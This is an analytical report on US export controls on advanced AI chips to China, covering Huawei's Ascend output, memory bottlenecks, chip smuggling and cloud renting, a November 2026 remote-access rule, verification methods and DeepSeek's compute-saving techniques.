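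Wafer supply should become less of a problem. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, and Huawei is building its own factories, some of which the equipment controls didn't cover. But SMIC can't use all its capacity for Huawei's AI chips, because it also makes Huawei's phone chips and chips for rivals such as Cambricon, which hoped to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

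### Estimates of Huawei's output from 2025 to 2027

In 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Congress that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. According to The Wire China's *Nvidia Uses The Specter of Huawei to Make Its Chip Exports Case* (2026), Nvidia, which was lobbying for permission to sell in China, predicted in a report to the government that Huawei alone would sell a million, and warned that it would be able to "satisfy global AI chip demand". Nvidia's number was closer to later estimates than Lutnick's. But much of Huawei's output that year used TSMC's dies and Korean memory, so it was not a measure of what Chinese factories could make by themselves.

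The more independent estimates agree fairly well when expressed as computing power rather than chip counts. McGuire deliberately assumed high production figures for Huawei in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

| Estimate | Year | Huawei's chips | Huawei's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 2025 | 800,000 | about 5% of Nvidia's |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | just under 4% of Nvidia's |
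| CFR | 2026 | 2 million | about 4% of Nvidia's |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | – | 1% to 2% of US output |
| CFR | 2027 | 4 million | about 2% of Nvidia's |

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips and US output at 6.89 million. Feith gave these figures in testimony published by the Hudson Institute.

McGuire multiplied an assumed number of chips by their published performance, while Epoch AI started from the memory supply. Epoch AI put Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. These estimates are not wholly independent, because Epoch AI took its forecasts of memory production from SemiAnalysis, which much of the debate about Chinese chips relies on.

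Shipments are a partial check on Epoch AI's total for Huawei. Huawei delivered 572,000 AI chips to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in Exame's *A Nvidia perde terreno na China. Até onde as chinesas podem avançar?* (2026). Huawei would need to deliver about 930,000 more in the second half to reach Epoch AI's total, a steep but possible rise. The half-year figure is already nearly three times the number that Lutnick gave for the whole of 2025. Other Chinese designers, mainly Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, shipped nearly another 400,000, so Huawei's numbers leave out a substantial part of the industry. If Huawei has 80% of the industry's computing power, the Chinese total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 5% of Nvidia's.

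Huawei's AI chip output could stop growing temporarily once its foreign parts run out. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), it could make chips equal to about 1 million H100s in 2028, barely more than its 2026 total using memory from all sources. Huawei will probably make more than that because it can keep using ordinary memory and smuggled HBM. But Nvidia would be making the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100s by then. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as China could supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

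The reason for the gap changes over those two years. Epoch AI divides it into two parts:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte

Counting only Chinese chips that use Chinese HBM, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as China in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its lead in total computing power is nearly 200-fold. By 2028, CXMT's expansion cuts the memory gap to 11-fold, but Nvidia's processors improve so much that they get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, and the total lead is still about 100-fold. The ban on HBM therefore matters most now, while the lack of EUV lithography should matter more later and would still limit China if it solved its memory shortage.

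Huawei looks stronger relative to Nvidia in memory bandwidth, and therefore at running models, than in computing power. The chips it makes in 2028 would have about 3% of the total memory bandwidth of Nvidia's, but 1% of the computing power.

### What linking more chips can do

Jensen Huang asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why China couldn't just put "4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free", as ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts. He is right that AI calculations divide well. Several slow chips can each take part of a large multiplication and combine the results:

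speed of the system = number of chips × speed of each × share of the time they spend calculating

The last term falls as the number of chips rises, because the chips have to exchange more data. Huawei, which began as a telecoms company, has put much of its effort into fast optical connections. Its CloudMatrix 384 system can outperform Nvidia's comparable rack with worse chips because it connects 384 of them, while Nvidia's rack holds 72. Each of Huawei's 910C chips equals 0.8 of an H100, so the system equals about 300 H100s. Each Nvidia chip equals two and a half H100s, so the rack equals about 180.

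The CloudMatrix's main disadvantage is that it uses more electricity and silicon than the Nvidia system. It draws nearly four times as much power, according to Tom's Hardware, or about 2.3 times as much for each operation. China can supply the extra power, since it added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan. The card built on the 950PR uses about 600 watts, according to CNews' *Китай смеется над санкциями США* (2026), so 1.5 million of them would need 0.9 gigawatts, roughly the output of one large power station.

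Making enough chips is much harder for China than powering them. To match Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei would have to make about 46 million Ascend 950s. Excluding cooling, they would use 27 gigawatts, which is a lot even for China but conceivable. At the yields in the earlier calculation, making them would take about 270,000 wafers a month, more than four times SMIC's whole advanced capacity, and nearly 200 times as much HBM as China can supply to Huawei this year. Connecting chips makes one system faster but doesn't add to the country's total, so Huang's answer works for a company that can get enough Ascends but not for China as a whole.

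Huawei's newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects up to 8,192 chips. Unlike Nvidia's network within a rack, a network that size can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at the same time. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Engineers can reduce this congestion by assigning work so that most data moves between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders need to judge how well this works.

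Huawei's own advertising shows that its SuperPoD uses many more processors to make up for weaker ones. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data* repeats Huawei's comparison of the SuperPoD with a coming Nvidia system, the NVL144. The SuperPoD has 56.8 times as many processors but only 6.7 times the computing power, so each Nvidia processor must be about 8.5 times as powerful as a Huawei one. Nvidia was counting each of its two-die chips as two processors, so a complete Nvidia chip is about 17 times as powerful as a Huawei chip, almost exactly the gap that Epoch AI expects for 2027.

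### Huawei's next chips and LogicFolding

At its conference in September 2026, Huawei announced that its next chip, the Ascend 960, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Huawei plans for the 960 to have twice the performance of the 950, and to follow it with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026).

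Releasing the 960 earlier doesn't necessarily give China more computing power. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 with the same N+3 process as the 950, so most of the improvement has to come from putting more silicon into each chip. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The training version, the 960DT, has 288 gigabytes, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), three times as much as the smaller 950DT. The Chinese HBM that is enough for 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs would therefore be enough for only 80,000 960DTs. Even if each 960DT were twice as fast, their total computing power would be a third lower.

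Huawei is relying on a technique called LogicFolding for its chips in the 2030s. It splits a processor between two dies and bonds one on top of the other, which fits more transistors into each square millimetre without making them smaller. Some signals can also take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a "1.4 nanometre" process by 2031.

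The technique works in phones. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports that the Kirin 9050 in Huawei's latest phone uses it. Huawei reports 54% higher density, 41% lower power use and a 13% higher top speed. Epoch AI points out that the power saving and the extra speed belong to different settings, so a user can't have both at once.

Stacking is harder for AI chips than for phone chips because AI chips give off far more heat and two large dies are much less likely to both be free of defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone example, about half of two-layer stacks would work at phone size, but only about 1% would at 800 square millimetres. Testing the dies before bonding them would avoid much of that loss. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack denser dies in 2028.

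LogicFolding also does little to increase the number of chips China can make. A folded processor with twice the transistors still uses twice the silicon, stacked instead of side by side, so SMIC has to process about as many wafers as it would without folding. Folding could make each Ascend faster and more efficient, but China would still need the extra wafers and memory.

Forecasters have both underestimated and overestimated China's ability to make chips. In 2023 Patel and colleagues expected a Chinese 5-nanometre-class chip in 2025 or 2026, and SMIC's N+3 process roughly met that forecast, which many people had doubted. They also calculated that SMIC's planned 7-nanometre factory could support more than 10 million processors of the H100's size a year. This wasn't a production forecast, but they treated capacity as a solved problem. They noted that nothing then restricted China's supply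 of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Washington restricted it fifteen months later.

### How Liang's claims compare

In the leaked transcript, Liang told investors in May 2026 that four Huawei chips equal one of Nvidia's. He didn't specify which chips, but the ratio is reasonable for Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950. The B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as the 950 on 8-bit numbers and 6.75 times as fast on 4-bit ones, but it has only twice the memory bandwidth of the 950DT. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, a fourfold difference equals nearly three years of progress.

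Liang also said that Huawei's 950 system could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks "in performance and price", in Wu's translation. The claim about raw performance is believable, since Huawei can add chips until the totals match. Whether the claim about price holds depends on the country. Epoch AI assumes about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300, so four Huawei chips would cost twice as much as the Nvidia chip they replace. But in April 2026 a Chinese buyer paid about $125,000 per chip for a B300 server. That price also covers other parts, but the Huawei system could well be cheaper by comparison. Liang's price claim is plausible in China largely because Nvidia's chips are so hard to get there.

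Software is a further problem. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers helping on site, but gave up and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Liang later said that Huawei's hardware and software presented no obstacle and that its only problem was too little capacity. That may be truer now than it was during the failed attempt, because DeepSeek has since published tools for programming the Ascend 950.

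According to ChinaTalk, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it gave the big internet companies. These chips equal about 8,000 H100s, which would add 40% to the 20,000 that DeepSeek then had. But the allocation was 8% of the 200,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, thought a model of the largest size would need. He was buying Huawei's chips mainly to support the Chinese chip industry.

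Liang expected the shortage of capacity to last through 2028 but doubted that it would continue five years on. That's plausible if he meant that Chinese companies would be able to buy as many Huawei chips as they wanted. Kiến Thức reports that in October 2026 Huawei's Xu Zhijun was still ruling out large exports because demand at home exceeded supply. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, 18 times as many wafers go to HBM as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. This would transform the Chinese market. But if Nvidia kept growing at the pace projected for 2026 to 2028, Huawei would still produce only 3% or 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

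### The production figure to watch

A good measure of whether the controls still work is the computing power of the AI chips that China makes each year with its own processors and its own HBM, as a share of Nvidia's output. Washington can still try to cut off foreign dies and memory, but that would not stop China from making chips that need neither. The number of chips that Huawei ships is a worse measure because, by McGuire's figures, Huawei could double its output to 4 million in 2027 and still fall further behind Nvidia.

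If both countries put the same fraction of their chips into their largest training runs, the rough formula given earlier gives a lag of 40 months for a share of 1%, and one year for a share of 25%. These figures assume that China uses only chips it makes itself. Its actual lag is shorter, partly because many of its chips come from abroad. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65% of the computing power available to China in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

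A share of 25% for two years running would be strong evidence that the controls were no longer effective, because even perfect enforcement against imports would then hold China back by no more than about a year. Reaching that share in 2028 would take chips equal to nearly 25 million H100s, but Epoch AI's central estimate for Huawei is about 1 million. In Epoch's forecast, the gap halves in two years, from about 200-fold to 100-fold. If it kept halving at that rate, China would reach 25% in about 2037. China could get there earlier if CXMT matched SK Hynix's yields sooner than expected, but this would help only until processors became the limit. After that, China would probably need EUV machines of its own.

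## Whether smuggling and rented computing power defeat the controls

Chinese-made chips supply only part of the computing power that Chinese AI companies use. Much of the rest comes from American-designed chips, which the companies import under licence, buy from smugglers or rent in data centres abroad. The controls can still hold these companies back if smuggling and renting are expensive and limited, but not if both can grow as fast as demand.

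### How much each route supplies

The fullest recent count of China's computing power is an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress. It covers chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing power rented through foreign cloud companies. The study put the total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, according to ServerNews, and projected 8.8 million in 2027. Rented computing power made up about 24% of the total and smuggled chips about 22%, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. Each share is roughly a million H100-equivalents.

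Renting was also growing fastest. The institute expected it to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which would have been more than two-fifths of the total growth in China's computing power. The study came out before the November rule, and the institute used it to call for such a rule.

The percentages look more exact than they are, because smugglers keep no public accounts and cloud companies rarely name their customers. Other researchers have published ranges instead: the Center for a New American Security (2025), Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

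| Estimate | What it measures | Middle figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security, June 2025 | Smuggled chips' share of China's training compute | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | China's total, in H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |
| King, May 2026 | H100-equivalents rented from cloud companies | none | 670,000 to 9 million |

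Epoch AI started from indictments and press investigations, which pointed to nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and then allowed for undetected cases. Its middle figure implies that those sources covered a little under half of all smuggling. If they covered only a fifth, the total would be 1.5 million. King's range is even wider because she started from the 16 million H100-equivalents that big American cloud companies own and asked how many of them Chinese customers could be using.

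Estimates can also change because analysts change their models. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that ChinaTalk's analysts estimated in April that remote access supplied more than a third of China's compute, but in November, using a new model, they put it at a fifth. The estimate fell even though the capacity that Chinese companies probably rent in Malaysia and Indonesia had grown by about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October. The evidence supports the claim that smuggling and remote access each supply a substantial share of China's compute, but it doesn't establish which supplies more.

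### Smuggled chips

Typically, a company in a country where it needs no licence orders servers, declares itself the final user and sends them on to China. Prosecutors have described several such schemes. In March 2026 they charged three people associated with the American server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder. According to the charges, an intermediary bought about 2.5 billion dollars' worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least 510 million dollars' worth went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Many reports give the larger figure as the size of the scheme, but Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* separates the two. The case is continuing, and no court has found the three guilty.

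In a smaller case, Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty, admitting that they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*. More than $50 million of the money was wired from China.

Trade statistics suggest that such cases are not isolated. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have a strong reason to falsify export papers in Malaysia, where American officials might look, and less reason to falsify import papers in China. The missing $3.2 billion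 would buy a little over 100,000 H100-equivalents at the American price of a B300 server. But countries often record the same trade differently, and not every server contains AI chips.

Searches of individual shipments find much less smuggling. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company registers to trace how restricted Nvidia chips reach China. Diario TI reports that she found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about 13.4 million dollars, and at least 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had acquired. That is a tiny fraction of any estimate in the table, so either most smuggling leaves no such records or there is less of it than the modellers think. The court cases favour the first explanation. According to AktienCheck's *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), Jensen Huang told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that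 he believed smuggling was happening, after saying for years that there was no evidence of it.

Liang Wenfeng referred to this market when he explained to his investors why Huawei had promised more chips to the big internet companies than to DeepSeek. He said those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation of the leaked minutes. It is unclear from the remark how many chips he meant, or whether DeepSeek would buy or rent them. But it is consistent with larger companies being more cautious, since they have more foreign business to lose if Washington punishes them. If his explanation is right, smuggled chips go disproportionately to smaller laboratories, some of which train China's best models. A modest number of smuggled chips could then matter more than their share of China's total suggests.

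### Rented chips

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't legally buy. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 advanced chips this way, according to a newspaper investigation that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites. Renters use the chips over the internet, except when they need to move very large amounts of data. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on them, then fly home with it.

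Rented chips matter more for training than their share of the total suggests, because they are usually in large clusters of the newest hardware. ChinaTalk estimates that they supply a third of the compute China can use for its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories that they were developed with Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B300. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

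The best-known company under suspicion is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that reportedly bought at least 7.5 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. It could legally buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers but not send them to China, and American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether it did. Reuters reports that in late November 2026 Washington put Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, which in effect ends its supply. Nvidia says it had already stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The blacklisting doesn't disable the chips Megaspeed had acquired by then.

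### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP, whether at one site or across linked sites. BIS counts a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the limit still applies if the company rents through a subsidiary in Singapore. The same limit applies to Macau and to other countries under an American arms embargo.

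Under the limit, a customer could rent about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each, but only about 214 of the much stronger B300s, or just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. A cluster at the limit could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take it more than ten years.

BIS set stricter rules for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it judged that chips sent there were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. It now requires a licence for any advanced AI chip sent to these countries, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipments every month.

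Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or drop those customers. Officials will decide on applications case by case, and according to ChinaTalk the rule does not state what they will consider. BIS expects only about a hundred extra applications a year.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products a user sees. A data centre doesn't need a licence if its Chinese customers use the chips only to rank, filter or suggest things, not to generate them. But the same chips can do both, and Chris McGuire, whose comparison of Nvidia and Huawei appears earlier, said that a broad reading of the exemption could become "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video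 platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs enormous recommender systems for TikTok and also trains advanced AI models, and an inspector can't tell from the hardware which of the two its rented chips are doing.

Data centres inside the United States are also outside the rule for now, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

A less noticed part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign factories make. Factories and packaging companies could previously clear some of these chips through self-certification, but BIS no longer allows this. TSMC and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to customers including ByteDance and Baidu. This could matter a good deal, since Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* forecasts that Chinese suppliers will deliver 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, about 1 million of them made in foreign factories.

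### What inspectors can establish

In 2025 BIS had eight export-control officers around the world, including only one, in Singapore, for all of Southeast Asia. It should have 20 by the end of 2026, including new ones in Malaysia and Thailand, and 65 a year later if Congress approves the money. The officers arrange visits to data centres and warehouses and check that the chips are there. Owners usually cooperate, because refusing can lead to blacklisting.

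An inspection visit can still fail. In December 2025 an officer went to a Southeast Asian warehouse to verify servers in what became the Super Micro case. According to the indictment, the people there showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones, which were already in China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) adds that one of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. It recommends that inspectors check the identity of everyone present and test that the equipment runs. Inspectors also need a list of the chips that should be at the site, which current rules don't require most owners to keep.

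Avellar and Grunewald rate ten methods by how well they work and how much access they need. They consider paper records weak, because people forge them, and video tours better but open to AI-generated fakes. One of their stronger proposals is to ask an owner to deliver particular chips, chosen at random by serial number, to an American embassy or consulate within a day or two. The strength of this method comes from sampling:

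chance of finding a missing chip = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of chips requested)

If an owner has sent a tenth of its chips to China, a request for 30 chips has a 96% chance of including at least one that the owner can't produce. If only 1% are missing, the chance falls to 26%. The method is therefore likely to catch large-scale diversion but could easily miss a few stolen servers.

Another proposal uses the time that a chip takes to answer a message. Each advanced chip contains a secret key with which it can prove its identity to a trusted server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

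greatest possible distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away, so it can't be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be congested. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under 1 million dollars and the servers 2.5 to 12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the value of the chips. They also warn that a skilled opponent could manipulate the timing or take over one of the trusted servers. The method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when the Super Micro servers allegedly disappeared.

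Nvidia has built software to check where its chips are, but leaves customers to decide whether to use it. The company opposes the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks compulsory. A House committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026.

Even reliable location checks would not stop remote access, because a rented chip in Johor is where its owner says it is. To enforce the November rule, officials have to know who the customer is, who owns it, and what it does with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose stricter identity checks and audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. They rate both as only moderately effective, because companies can hide their ownership behind intermediaries.

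### Whether the leaks make the controls pointless

Even if nearly half of China's computing power comes through smuggling and renting, the controls may still be useful. Lennart Heim argues in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) that they slow China down by imposing costs, though they are not an absolute barrier, and that they affect a country's whole AI industry more than any single training run. A determined laboratory can usually collect enough chips for one good model, but equipping every laboratory and serving hundreds of millions of users is much harder.

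Prices support his point about cost. In April 2026, B300 servers sold for about 80% more in China than elsewhere. Later that year, Tom's Hardware reported a price of 2.8 million dollars in China, nearly five times the price of about 600,000 elsewhere. It calls the machine a rack, but the price fits a server with eight chips. With compute doubling every six months, a laboratory that bought all its chips at that price would be about thirteen months behind an American one with the same budget. Few laboratories buy all their chips this way, and the figure may reflect a handful of desperate purchases. But if smuggling could easily grow with demand, as Chatham House suggests, sellers could not charge such a premium.

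There is also direct evidence that smuggling and renting don't meet demand. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to BIS for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have added about as much compute as China rents in total. Chinese companies have also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards this year. These cards are a poor substitute for data-centre AI chips, and the companies would probably not have bought them if they could get enough of those chips.

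The Institute for Progress attributes 46% of China's computing power to smuggling and renting. Without that share, China's lag would be about five months longer, by the rough formula given earlier. The institute also estimates that America has about 16 times China's computing power for training, which corresponds to a lag of two years, yet Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. If the sixteenfold figure already includes smuggled and rented chips, as it appears to, leaks can't explain this difference, and supporters of the controls who blame loopholes for the small gap in models need another explanation for most of it.

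The controls are much less effective against a small military buyer. The 56 chips that Kondi found at universities and research institutes could be plenty for work on a particular weapon, and no realistic number of inspectors will stop purchases of that size.

Enforcement against one route can also push buyers to another. When Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, China's server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. That is strong evidence that a government can obstruct smuggling. But when Nvidia cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half, more Chinese companies turned to renting, Tom's Hardware reports. The November rule could now push companies from renting to smuggling. Some people in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers may disappear and smuggle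 their chips into China. At the prices Tom's Hardware reports, they would get over $2 million more than the normal price for each server.

Moving existing chips from Johor to China would not add to China's compute, since Chinese companies were already using them. But it would make their access permanent, because Washington could no longer pressure data center owners in Malaysia to cut it off.

In ChinaTalk's model, every tenth of China's rented compute that the rule stops would set back China's most advanced computing capacity a little over a month by the end of 2028. Stopping half would set it back five or six months. The delay in China's AI models would probably be shorter, because Chinese laboratories can copy from American ones.

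### What Southeast Asian records could show in early 2027

Data-centre companies have begun to react. A day after the rule took effect, the Malaysian arm of the Dubai operator Damac gave up a deposit to cancel a 49-million-dollar land deal announced four days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the Chinese laboratory Zhipu has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips, and that the region now has spare capacity. These are early signs, and laboratories postpone models for many reasons. Records from the weeks after 17 February should be more informative.

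The large sites are few enough to watch. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is at three data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres will have to disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use. Power use shows whether chips are running but not for whom, so officials would need to compare it with customer lists and an inventory:

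| Power use after February | Customers | Chips on site | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | American or other non-Chinese companies | Present | China has lost the compute |
| Steady | The same Chinese companies, with licences or the recommender exemption | Present | The rule has changed little |
| Steady | New companies with unclear owners | Present | Chinese companies may be renting through intermediaries |
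| Much lower | Few | Present | The chips are idle, and China has lost the compute |
| Much lower | Few | Missing | The owner has moved them, possibly to China |

Aolani, a Singapore cloud company that had about $2.5 billion of hardware at the start of 2026, will be a useful test. Its major Chinese customer is ByteDance, and it wants American companies to make up at least 70% of its customers by the middle of 2027. If Aolani and its competitors find those American customers, the chips will serve American AI companies instead of Chinese ones. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects American policy to settle somewhere between strict enforcement and bargaining with Beijing. If it does, the records will probably show a mixture of the outcomes in the table.

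## Whether better methods can make up for fewer chips

Even with smuggled and rented chips, Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones, yet their best models come out only months after the best American models. Better methods might explain this, in which case a shortage of chips sets China back much less than US officials hope.

### Liang's claim of a twentieth

In the leaked transcript, Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek was two years behind the United States and had a twentieth of its compute. He wanted to raise that fraction and cut the lag to six months, or even three. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) reports that institutions that invested in DeepSeek told a Chinese newspaper the content was genuine, though a note in the leaked document warns that some numbers may be wrong.

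The figure of one-twentieth is believable for the largest training runs. DeepSeek's biggest model, V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters, about a sixteenth of the 800 billion that Liang attributed to the largest models. The two-year lag is harder to rely on, because Liang also gave lags of 6 to 12 months and 12 to 18 months alongside it. What the one-twentieth figure means depends heavily on which lag is right.

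The rough formula used so far counts only the growth of compute, which is about fourfold a year. Methods improve as well, and Amodei guessed that they cut the cost of a given result to a quarter each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then doubles every three months instead of every six. If both countries learn new methods at the same time:

lag in months ≈ 3 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

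This halves the lags that the simpler formula gives, so a twentyfold gap in compute corresponds to a lag of 13 months. DeepSeek's methods are probably better than American ones if its lag is shorter than that, and probably worse if it is longer.

| DeepSeek's lag | American lead in effective compute | DeepSeek's methods, if it has a twentieth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4-fold | 5 times better |
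| 12 months | 16-fold | slightly better |
| 18 months | 64-fold | 3 times worse |
| 24 months | 256-fold | 13 times worse |

In 2024 Liang thought Chinese laboratories needed four times the compute for the same result. With a twentyfold gap in compute as well, they would be 19 months behind. Zhang, citing the minutes, reports a lag of 12 to 18 months, which would mean that by 2026 DeepSeek had roughly caught up in methods or was still somewhat behind. Amodei's rate is a guess, and a slower one would make DeepSeek look better. But a laboratory with a twentieth of the compute can stay within a year of the leaders simply by keeping up with everyone else's methods.

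### How DeepSeek saves computing power

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter for every token. DeepSeek uses a "mixture of experts", which divides much of the model into small blocks called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for each token.

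This saving creates a new problem because the experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. If the router keeps sending tokens to the same experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. DeepSeek's software corrects this imbalance after each training step by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

DeepSeek also compresses the memory a model needs for attention, which lets it use earlier tokens to choose the next one. Models usually store two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key for finding the token and a value for using it. These lists make up the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation and takes up scarce HBM. DeepSeek's models instead store one much shorter list from which they can recover both. According to ChinaTalk, this cut the memory needed by the 2024 V2 model to between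 5% and 13% of what the usual design needs.

DeepSeek also used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones for most of the multiplication in V3's training. Chips of the H100's generation process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast and have half as much data to move. The larger rounding errors can ruin a long training run, so DeepSeek kept sensitive steps at higher precision. It also scheduled the work so that chips sent data to each other while they calculated, which reduced the time lost to the H800's slow connections.

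*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek's V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta that performed no better. Training Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours, eleven times the 2.79 million for V3. Llama also uses eleven times as many parameters for each token, all 405 billion of them, and the two models trained on similar amounts of text. The mixture of experts could therefore account for the whole saving, with V3's other techniques making up for slower connections between chips and the extra traffic between experts.

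The compute DeepSeek reported for training V3 fits the known relationship between compute and results. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and amount of training text and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's number.

### What V3's 5.6 million dollars left out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training cost as $5.576 million. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s in less than two months. It calculated the cost by multiplying the total chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

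| Stage | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 |
| Post-training, which teaches the model to answer and reason | 5,000 |

The report states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The total also excludes salaries, and a company that owns its chips also has to pay for those that are not working on the final run.

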